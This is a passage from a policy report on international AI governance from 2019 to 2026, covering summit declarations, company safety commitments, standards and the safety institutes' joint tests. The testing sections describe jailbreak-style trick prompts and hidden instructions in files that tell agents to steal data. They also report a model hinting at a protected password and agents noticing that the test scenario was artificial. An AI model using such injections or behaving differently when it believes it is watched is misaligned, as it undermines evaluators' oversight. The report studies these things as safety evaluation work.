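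The New Delhi declaration replaces "risks" in the Bletchley sentence with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and it omits the reference to addressing the risks. In the Bletchley text, the sentence follows a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not. The New Delhi declaration has no equivalent warning, and the words "safety", "risk", "harm" and "frontier" do not appear in it.

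The two texts also differ on the role of developers. The Bletchley signatories said that companies building frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and mentioned testing as one way to meet it. In New Delhi, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies, but did not ask companies for anything specific.

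New members do not fully explain the change, because 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye, also endorsed the New Delhi text. But the United States had a new government, and its refusal to sign in Paris had shown the Indian hosts that a more demanding text might lose them the American signature. India also had its own reasons to shift the focus. It had few powerful computers and no frontier developer, so affordable access to AI may well have been a more pressing problem for it than the behaviour of a model in California. The hosts could have added access to the agenda and kept the language on catastrophic risk, but they would probably have had fewer signatories.

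### What companies promised in Seoul

Governments also used the summits to collect promises from companies. The most detailed are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

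Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy setting out how it will find and control severe risks from its models, before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires each company to assess risks before releasing a model and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The company must also explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if it cannot. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

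This promise is much stronger than anything in the governments' declarations, but the companies kept considerable freedom. Each sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. It can withhold commercially sensitive details, though it should share more with its home government. It can also change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons.

The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as outside testing, protection against theft and public reporting. The list matches, almost item by item, eight commitments that the White House obtained from mostly American companies in 2023, so evidence on those older pledges is also relevant to the Seoul commitments.

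### Whether companies kept their promises

Of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, 12 had published one by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that tests AI models, shows that six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the French company Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its own devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists the same eight as having failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories.

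The Seoul pledge probably prompted some of the twelve frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in the first eleven days of February 2025, just before the deadline, and this timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed, so the pledge changed nothing for them at first.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the twelve frameworks with practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores so that others can check them.

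Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so some of the shortfall comes from not adopting measures that a competitor already uses. The difference between the median and the combined best practice was largest for responsibility and oversight, at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how severity would be measured.

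These scores don't measure how far companies broke their commitments. The Seoul text does not require an internal audit department, and a young industry would probably do badly against standards from aviation. The scores also don't show what companies do in practice, which could be better or worse than what their documents describe. One of the researchers also led the work on the benchmark.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. In Seoul, the companies had promised to explain changes publicly, so a company that loosens its policy without explanation has arguably broken one of the few commitments that outsiders can check.

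*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined companies' conduct as well as documents. It divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report security flaws, and searched for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024.

| | Score |
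|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| Average of the 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had much less time than the others. The result on model weights is more worrying, because eleven companies scored zero and anyone who steals the weights has the model. Some of these companies may protect their weights well but score zero because they don't disclose how. The study counted silence as failure, although companies had promised to publish only some of what it looked for. Some signatories also mostly don't build models. But a government can't rely on security it has no way to check.

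The six companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier safety, had the six highest scores. They may have kept their promises better, or they may already have been doing more of these things. The study does not establish which explanation is correct, and Downs and colleagues raised the same problem about treaties. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a pledge.

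### Anthropic's revised pledge

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Other companies later wrote similar policies, and the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy in extreme cases follows much the same logic. Anthropic dropped its promise in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

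The case for the change is that if a company stops alone, its rivals may still build the dangerous model, and the company that took the risk seriously will then have less influence over how people use it. The objection is that the promise would matter only under competitive pressure, so a company that drops it because of that pressure has kept it only while doing so required no sacrifice.

Both arguments have some force, but either way the episode reflects badly on the Seoul commitments. Nineteen other companies had accepted the same duty to stop in extreme cases. If Anthropic had expected them to honour it, it would have had less reason to worry about stopping alone. The new condition also depends on what competitors do, and Stelling and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic had the highest score in their study,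 which suggests that it had taken its promise seriously before giving it up.

Legislators have started to give the frameworks some legal force. A California law, SB-53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies can also show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. One drawback of this approach is that if a company can be fined for breaking its own policy, its lawyers have a good reason to make the policy vague.

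### The Council of Europe's binding treaty

The 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, negotiated a treaty called a framework convention on AI over two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. They adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The treaty requires parties to make sure that AI respects human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions, and to have rules on transparency and oversight.

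In autumn 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed without ratifying, and China has not signed.

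The convention has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly excludes research and development on unreleased systems. For private companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's rules and taking "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose the rules, which the EU will apply through its existing AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

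Ratification therefore required little new law in the EU. The convention could still matter in countries with weaker rules, but it is mainly a human rights treaty. If a company trained a very dangerous model and kept it inside its own laboratory, the convention would not apply to most of that work.

### Institutions built, or less asked of more countries

The declarations of these seven years can be read favourably, as having created institutions and a common vocabulary, or less favourably, as a process in which governments kept adding signatories while asking less of them.

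| Text | Signatories | Main undertaking by governments |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | 42 countries | Promote and implement the principles |
| G20, 2019 | G20 members | Support the principles |
| UNESCO, 2021 | 193 countries | Apply the text voluntarily and report on it |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | The G7 and the EU | Call on companies to follow a code |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Intensify cooperation on frontier risks |
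| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, 2025 | 61 countries and organisations | Affirm shared priorities |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Take note of voluntary projects |

From Seoul onwards, each declaration required less than the last, which fits the unfavourable reading well. If early steps were building trust for later ones, the requirements should have grown. The growth in membership doesn't sufficiently explain the decline, since twice as many countries had agreed to a more specific text at UNESCO in 2021. A more likely reason is that the New Delhi summit needed the agreement of both the United States and China, while UNESCO needed only one of them.

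The favourable reading fits what governments and companies did between summits. The scientific report and the safety institutes lasted longer than the language that accompanied their creation, and American and European legislators now use the safety frameworks. Some of this would have happened without the summits. The British government had set up an AI safety taskforce months before the Bletchley summit, and announced a few days before the meeting that the taskforce would become an institute. The summit may still have helped persuade other governments to found their own institutes.

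Declarations seem to have achieved most when they set a specific task, gave it a date and made somebody responsible for it. The Bletchley hosts commissioned a report and appointed a chair. The Seoul companies each had to publish a document by February 2025, and more than half did. The ministers' plan for thresholds also had a date, but no single body was responsible for delivering them, and no thresholds appeared. The Helsinki Final Act's call for pollution monitoring had likewise given governments a specific project to start.

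The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Safety is therefore back on the agenda, at least in name. The Swiss government put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, in charge of the preparations.

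Swiss aims have become more modest since the announcement. In February 2026 President Guy Parmelin wanted the summit to focus on international law and help build commonly accepted global rules (BOOM, *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*). In July Albert Rosti, another member of the government, spoke of stable and effective processes for international dialogue (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026). By August the aim was "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the event (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Lasting projects would be useful, but governments can start them without agreeing on any common rules.

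## Joint tests and shared AI safety standards, 2017 to 2026

The summit declarations left most of the technical detail to others. Standards committees had been working on it since 2017, and after the Bletchley summit several governments set up institutes that tested the same AI models and compared their results.

### How countries write an AI standard

ISO and the IEC, two private organisations in Geneva, publish many of the world's technical standards. Their members are national bodies, which send experts to committees on particular subjects. In 2017 they set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) reports that by August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers. It had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more.

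A new standard usually begins with a proposal from a member. If most of those voting approve it and at least five promise to supply experts, the experts write a draft. Members comment on it, often in several rounds, until the committee has tried to resolve every serious objection. The national bodies then vote, and the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A second vote on the final text may follow. The process often takes about three years. Each country has one vote, so Rwanda's vote formally counts as much as that of the United States.

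The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI it builds or uses. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, and assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people and society. It must then choose measures to deal with the risks, audit itself and have its senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 possible measures, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the requirements, as they did for Anthropic in January 2025.

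ISO/IEC 42001 covers very little about the dangers specific to frontier AI. It contains no test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or deceive its evaluators, and it sets no capability level at which a company must stop. Each organisation decides how much risk it will accept, so two companies can hold the same certificate while tolerating very different levels of risk. The commitments companies made in Seoul have the same weakness.

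Fort's classification of standards helps to explain the gap. Some standards define terms, some describe how to manage a process, some specify how to measure a property, some set the performance a product must reach, and some let different systems work together. ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard. A rule that no company may release a model above a certain level of hacking skill would be a performance standard, and would also need a measurement standard. By 2024 the standards bodies had worked mostly on terminology and were just moving on to processes.

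### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO standards are voluntary, but buyers can insist on them. A hospital or ministry may refuse to buy AI from a supplier without a certificate, and the supplier may then demand one from the company whose model it uses. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* suggests that safety could become a selling point for AI as it did for cars. An American government agency has crash-tested new cars since the 1970s, and most manufacturers willingly take part in its five-star ratings because they can advertise the results. The comparison works less well for the most severe AI risks. Drivers want safe cars because they ride in them, but a firm that buys an AI model for its call centre has little reason to pay extra to stop another customer from using the model to design a weapon.

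International standards also carry weight in trade law. A World Trade Organization agreement requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002 Peru used this rule to defeat an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, although an international food standard allowed the name for others. A government that ignored a suitable ISO standard when writing its AI rules could face a similar challenge. However, the agreement covers only goods, and companies supply most frontier AI as an online service.

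The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's official journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Regulators must then presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, a rule known as the presumption of conformity. A company may use a different method, but it must show that the method satisfies those requirements.

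The Commission requested these AI standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the committees missed. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures, including letting some drafts skip the final vote, so that the main standards would be available by the end of 2026. The first, on quality management, went out for public comment that month. ISO/IEC 42001 could not replace that standard because it lets organisations set their own objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights.

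The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI built into regulated products, and from December 2027 instead of August 2026 for other high-risk systems. A major reason was that companies would otherwise have had to comply before they knew what compliance involved. The delayed standards do not cover the largest general-purpose models, for which the EU relies on its code of practice.

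### The institutes and their network

The AI safety institutes were meant to supply some of the missing science. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical government institutions with no regulatory powers. In 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The EU's AI Office, which does similar work, is also a regulator. Most of the other institutes can test a frontier model before release only if its developer agrees.

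Cooperation began between pairs of countries. In April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on close collaboration between their AI safety institutes, and CSIS lists further partnerships between Britain and Canada, Britain and France, and the United States and the EU. A month later ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024). They expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and an aim to make their technical methods more compatible. The statement set no budget, goals or deadlines for the network.

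The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but did not join as separate members.

Within about a year, the British and American institutes and the international network had dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change that UKTN's *AI safety institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) links to a focus on national security. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. After a meeting in San Diego that December, the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK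 Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The American body changed its name again in October 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its new mandate. The centre still evaluates risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, but it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. These added duties may make it harder for other members to accept an American proposal as neutral science. The centre also assesses foreign systems on its own, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

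Elections in Britain and the United States offer a rough test of whether the network depended on the ministers who started it. The British government that signed the Seoul statement lost power six weeks later. Its successor kept the institute and took on the job of coordinating the network, which suggests that the work had gained some support beyond those ministers. The American institute also survived, and the United States remained a member of the network, but it is not listed as a participant in either of the two joint exercises of 2025.

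### The first joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first exercise in November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a text. The topics were fairly harmless, and the institutes had no secrets about the model to protect because it was public.

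In late 2024 the British and American institutes went further and jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They examined the models' skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development. Both developers gave access voluntarily. The tests show that two close allies can examine unreleased models together, but they provide little evidence about whether a wider group could.

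### Ten languages

The network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages, and a parallel exercise covered cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language tests. Singapore's institute ran two models that anyone could download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

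The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were designed to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, and the rest concerned privacy, copyright, and violent and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had native speakers check them. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people from the participating institutes then graded the answers too.

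On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, with the largest gaps around 10 to 15 percentage points. Protection against trick prompts was weakest. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages, so developers can't assume that English is always safest.

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, using the same settings as Singapore but slightly different computing environments. In Japan's tests, trick prompts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The Japanese team also found that one model answered 62% of one set of Japanese prompts in English, which made it unclear what the test was measuring.

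The automated judge was often too lenient. Japanese graders found 81 of 400 answers from one model unacceptable, but the judge flagged only 41 of them. If the human grades were right, a laboratory that relied on the judge would have reported about half the true failure rate. The judge commonly missed answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one French test, a model was told to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but added that it was not "Delta012", and the judge counted this as a success.

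Human grading had problems too. French and English graders disagreed about whether similar answers on disabling copyright protection were detailed enough to be useful. In Canada, the Cantonese graders found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer made sense, because Canadian copyright in his work had expired in 2016. Countries that want a common test of illegal requests first have to decide whose law applies.

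### AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Nine members took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains the full results. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on hacking. The participants withheld the models' names because they wanted to learn about the tests, not to rank developers.

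For the part on fraud and leaks, Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which this time included Hindi but not Cantonese or Malay. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data. In a third group, a careless agent could cause harm by accident, for example by sending private information to someone with the same name as the intended recipient. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move.

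A large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open one passed 23%. These rates were well below those for ordinary conversation in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different. The rates measure skill as well as safety, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless request and, in some tasks, if it could not use its tools. In English, agents could not complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent might therefore score better without being more cautious, or be more dangerous because it could complete harmful tasks.

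Some agents also noticed that the situation was artificial. One made up a false identity for an American social security application and advised the user to treat "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Its behaviour in the test may not show what it would do if it thought the request was real.

Drawing on the previous round, the institutes used two automated judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet so they would not influence the human graders. But agents were harder to grade than conversations. Depending on the language, one judge's verdicts differed from the human graders' in 15–36% of cases, and the other's in 23–41%. People also disagreed about what counted as safe, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

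France varied the test by using a different model and rewriting the judge's instructions to record whether the agent had used its tools successfully. South Korea changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on the large closed model's safety score. It also found that larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, except for one that did worse than its smaller version on fraud, possibly because the judges had made mistakes.

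### How settings change a score

In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models as agents on two sets of security puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level puzzles) and Intercode (79 easier ones). The agents attempted each puzzle ten times. The laboratories first used identical settings, then changed one at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The United States did not take part, but its institute wrote the version of Cybench used in the exercise.

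| Setting | What the laboratories tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | One model did worse at high values; the other barely changed |
| Limit on text processed | 2.5 or 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) | Almost no gain from the higher limit |
| Instructions | Extra advice on how to reason | No significant effect |
| Tools | Removing one of two programming tools | No significant effect |
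| Attempts per puzzle | Up to ten | Results became more certain up to about five attempts |

Temperature may have affected the two models differently because one had other settings that limited how unusual its next word could be. These limits probably kept its answers sensible when the temperature rose. Two laboratories using different temperatures could therefore agree about one model and disagree about the other, and no single correction would make their scores comparable.

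The number of attempts matters even more when a laboratory reduces the results to a single score. Seah and colleagues found that one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others. If one laboratory counts a puzzle as solved when the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, the model scores at least 45 out of 79, or 57%. If a second laboratory counts only puzzles that the model solves every time, the score from the same attempts is at most 34 out of 79, or 43%.

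If a standard banned models that can solve more than half of the puzzles, the model could not be released under the first laboratory's rule but could be under the second's. The first rule is better for measuring danger, because a hacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. The second suits a company that wants an agent to repair its software, since the agent has to work every time. Governments would have to choose between the rules before a 50% limit had a definite meaning.

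This is a strong reason to agree on methods before limits, but governments shouldn't wait until the methods are perfect. Most of the settings in the hacking tests made little difference, so laboratories could settle those quickly and concentrate on the few that matter. The dispute over measuring nuclear tests showed that a government opposed to a limit can always ask for better measurements.

### Three groups of countries

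In 2024 Fort proposed that the institutes work on standards in three groups at once, because no single group would suit every standard. The first would be the Seoul signatories. The second would include the United States and China, with or without the other signatories. The third would be SC 42, where institutes could advise their national standards bodies. The ratings and examples in the table are Fort's.

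| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Testing, measurement and management, including safety thresholds |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Management, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| Open to all countries | Low | High | Low | Terminology, and standards that help systems work together |

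The division makes sense because the standards require different amounts of trust. Countries can agree on what "AI system" means without revealing anything. Incident plans are useful to rivals because each wants the other to handle an accident well, and a plan does not have to describe the model that failed. A shared threshold for dangerous capabilities requires much more trust, because the parties have to agree on how much risk is tolerable and show each other how they measure it.

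The network has partly followed the first route by comparing methods among governments that are mostly allies, but it has not set any thresholds. The new American mandate also makes the group less like-minded than it was in 2024. The second route has the most obvious gap, since the United States and China have discussed AI safety without publishing a common standard. For the third, Fort suggests shared methods of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This seems premature, because Fort also cites an American government plan that lists interpretability among the subjects needing more basic research before anyone can standardise them.

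A small group can write a standard first and submit it to SC 42 later, which could make it more widely acceptable. But countries that had no part in the first draft, especially China, may still see it as someone else's rule. Medicines regulators faced the same problem, but China eventually joined them.

### Slow committees and powerful companies

Critics of AI standards object that committees are too slow. SC 42 typically reviews a standard every five years, and ChatGPT did not exist five years before the autumn of 2026. Defenders reply that a committee can begin a revision whenever it chooses, and that process standards, such as a requirement to audit risks, should outlast any particular model. They are right, but this does not help with dangerous capabilities, where the tests themselves go out of date. Small groups offer more hope. The network moved from testing conversations to testing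 agents in five months, although it was writing lessons for evaluators, which no parliament or national standards body had to approve.

Companies also have much influence over standards because they employ many of the experts and can afford to send them to meetings for years. According to Fort, the national delegations on SC 42 mostly lack deep knowledge of AI and rely on domestic interests for information, which could let industry capture the process. The proposed remedy is for the institutes to advise the delegations, since they have technical staff and no products to sell.

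That would help only if the institutes are independent enough. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the institutes' close relations with industry might affect their impartiality. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that asked Congress in October 2024 to give the American institute a legal basis. They may have wanted a competent evaluator, or expected one without regulatory powers to cause them little trouble. An institute that relies on voluntary access also risks losing that access if it pushes for a standard a developer dislikes. Governments could reduce this risk by legally requiring developers to provide access.

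Cost is another barrier to outside scrutiny. ISO and the IEC sell most of their standards, so a small charity may have to pay to find out what a certified company has promised. The institutes do not depend on such sales. Singapore put the data and scoring methods from the language exercise into Moonshot, a free testing toolkit, so researchers who doubt the results can rerun the tests.

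## Jointly funded AI safety research, 2020 to 2026

In the institutes' joint tests, each country could pay its own evaluators. Joint research is harder to arrange because governments must decide whose scientists receive the money and who picks the projects. In the early 2020s they mostly avoided this by agreeing on research questions and leaving each country to fund its own work. The main exception is the Alignment Project, a fund for AI safety research that Britain launched in 2025 with money from governments, companies and charities.

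### Common pots, virtual pots and payment in kind

In a common pot, several funders pay into one fund, a panel ranks all the proposals together, and the fund pays for the best ones, whichever country they come from. A virtual pot uses the same joint ranking, but each country pays only its own researchers, so no money crosses a border.

Suppose countries A, B and C pay 10, 6 and 4 million, and every project costs 1 million. A panel picks the best 20 proposals, of which 8 come from A, 4 from B and 8 from C.

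| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment (millions) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| Proposals among the best 20 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Projects funded from a common pot | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20, all from the best 20 |
| Projects funded from a virtual pot | 10, including 2 weaker ones | 6, including 2 weaker ones | 4 | 20, of which 16 are from the best 20 |

Under the virtual pot, four weaker proposals from A and B receive funding instead of four good ones from country C. If each weaker project is worth 80% of a project from the best 20, the programme loses 4% of its value, and if each is worth half, it loses 10%. The loss is small when a call attracts many more good proposals than it can fund, because the next proposals on each country's list are then nearly as good.

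Governments still often choose the virtual pot. With a common pot, country A might pay 10 million and its researchers receive 8 million, while country C pays 4 million and its researchers also receive 8 million. A minister in country A would have to defend that to parliament when the country's own universities want the money, and the law bars some funding agencies from paying foreigners. A common pot also gives country C little reason to pay more, since its researchers win the same grants whatever it contributes. In a virtual pot, a country that pays more gets more of its own projects funded.

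European research agencies sometimes combine the two, which they call mixed mode. If each of the three countries put a fifth of its payment into a common reserve, the reserve would hold 4 million. The money each country kept for its own researchers would pay for 8 projects in A, 4 in B and 3 in C, and the reserve could pay for 4 more in C. The programme would then fund 19 of the best 20 proposals, and no government would risk more than a fifth of its money on foreign researchers. This seems a sensible compromise when governments are more willing than their parliaments to trust each other's scientists.

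Funders can also contribute in kind, with equipment, staff or computing time, but the other members then have to agree on what the contribution is worth. A million pounds of cloud computing credit probably costs the company that gives it much less than that, and researchers can spend it only with that company. CERN could avoid most of these problems because its members paid in money, according to national income, for a machine they would all use.

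### Agreeing on questions without sharing a budget

The Global Partnership on AI, launched in June 2020, was an early attempt to organise AI research across borders. Its 15 founding members included Canada, France, India, the United States and the European Union. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported its expert groups, which worked on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work. The host governments paid for most of the centres' costs. The partnership had no common fund for outside researchers, so it could commission reports more easily than experiments. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI.

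A year after the launch, Brookings and CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, argued for large joint projects that would force governments to compromise. The Alignment Project later pooled money from several governments, but it consists of about 60 separate grants, and researchers can complete the work under each one without any government having to compromise.

The International AI Safety Report, begun at Bletchley, covers an earlier stage of research, establishing what scientists already know. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Experts named by the participating governments advise the writers, who decide the content themselves. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* describes the interim edition as a joint effort by 30 countries, including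 the United States and China, together with the EU and the United Nations.

Such a review can help funders by showing where the evidence is thin. It is also cheap, and a country can take part without revealing anything about its own models. But this also makes it a weak test of a government's commitment, because a government can help review the evidence and then fund no research. The writers may also face political pressure, especially if governments come to treat the report's conclusions as grounds for regulation.

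The Singapore Consensus moved from reviewing evidence to setting priorities. In April 2025 about 100 researchers and officials, including Americans and Chinese, met in Singapore and sorted safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after their release. Agreement among scientists from rival countries was useful because funders in one country could see what research their colleagues elsewhere thought was missing. But the list is broad enough to cover most existing safety projects, so a funder could endorse it without changing any grants.

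### The Alignment Project's funders and money

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. On 30 July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project to fund this research worldwide. The project's initial funding was over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

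In February 2026, on the last day of the New Delhi summit, ministers announced new funders and the first grants. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from DSIT, the British science ministry that includes the institute, reports total funding of £27 million and grants to 60 projects in 8 countries. The fund now has 16 backers.

| Kind of funder | Members | Sums announced separately |
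|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | UK AISI; UK Research and Innovation; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | None |
| Canadian bodies | Canadian AI Safety Institute; the research organisation CIFAR | $1 million |
| Australian government | AI Safety Institute | None |
| Companies | OpenAI; Microsoft; Amazon Web Services; Anthropic | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon |
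| Charities and investors | Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures; Renaissance Philanthropy | None |

The Alignment Project is only partly a pooled fund. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes it as a coalition whose members may accept different applicants, add their own scoring and set their own terms on publication. Universities and charities usually receive grants, and companies may receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business.

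Canada's part looks most like a virtual pot. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that the money goes to four projects, all led by researchers in Canada. Each gets $165,000 for one year and may get a second year of funding. Other money does cross borders. The grantees UK AISI has described include teams at Stanford, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, although no American public body is among the funders.

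### How the project chose its grants

The first call was for research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and on how to design systems that do not try. Researchers from universities, charities, start-ups and independent teams in any country could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, subject to financial and legal checks.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and 60 of those won funding. The other 41 shortlisted proposals went unfunded, so a virtual pot, in which each country funds only its own researchers, would probably have reduced the quality of this round only a little, provided that the good proposals were spread across the contributing countries.

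Selection had two stages. Applicants first sent a short proposal, which the institute's experts judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. UK AISI's *How to apply* allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, which is very short for 800 proposals. Each shortlisted team then worked for about a month with one of the institute's experts, known as a research sponsor, to improve its plan and budget.

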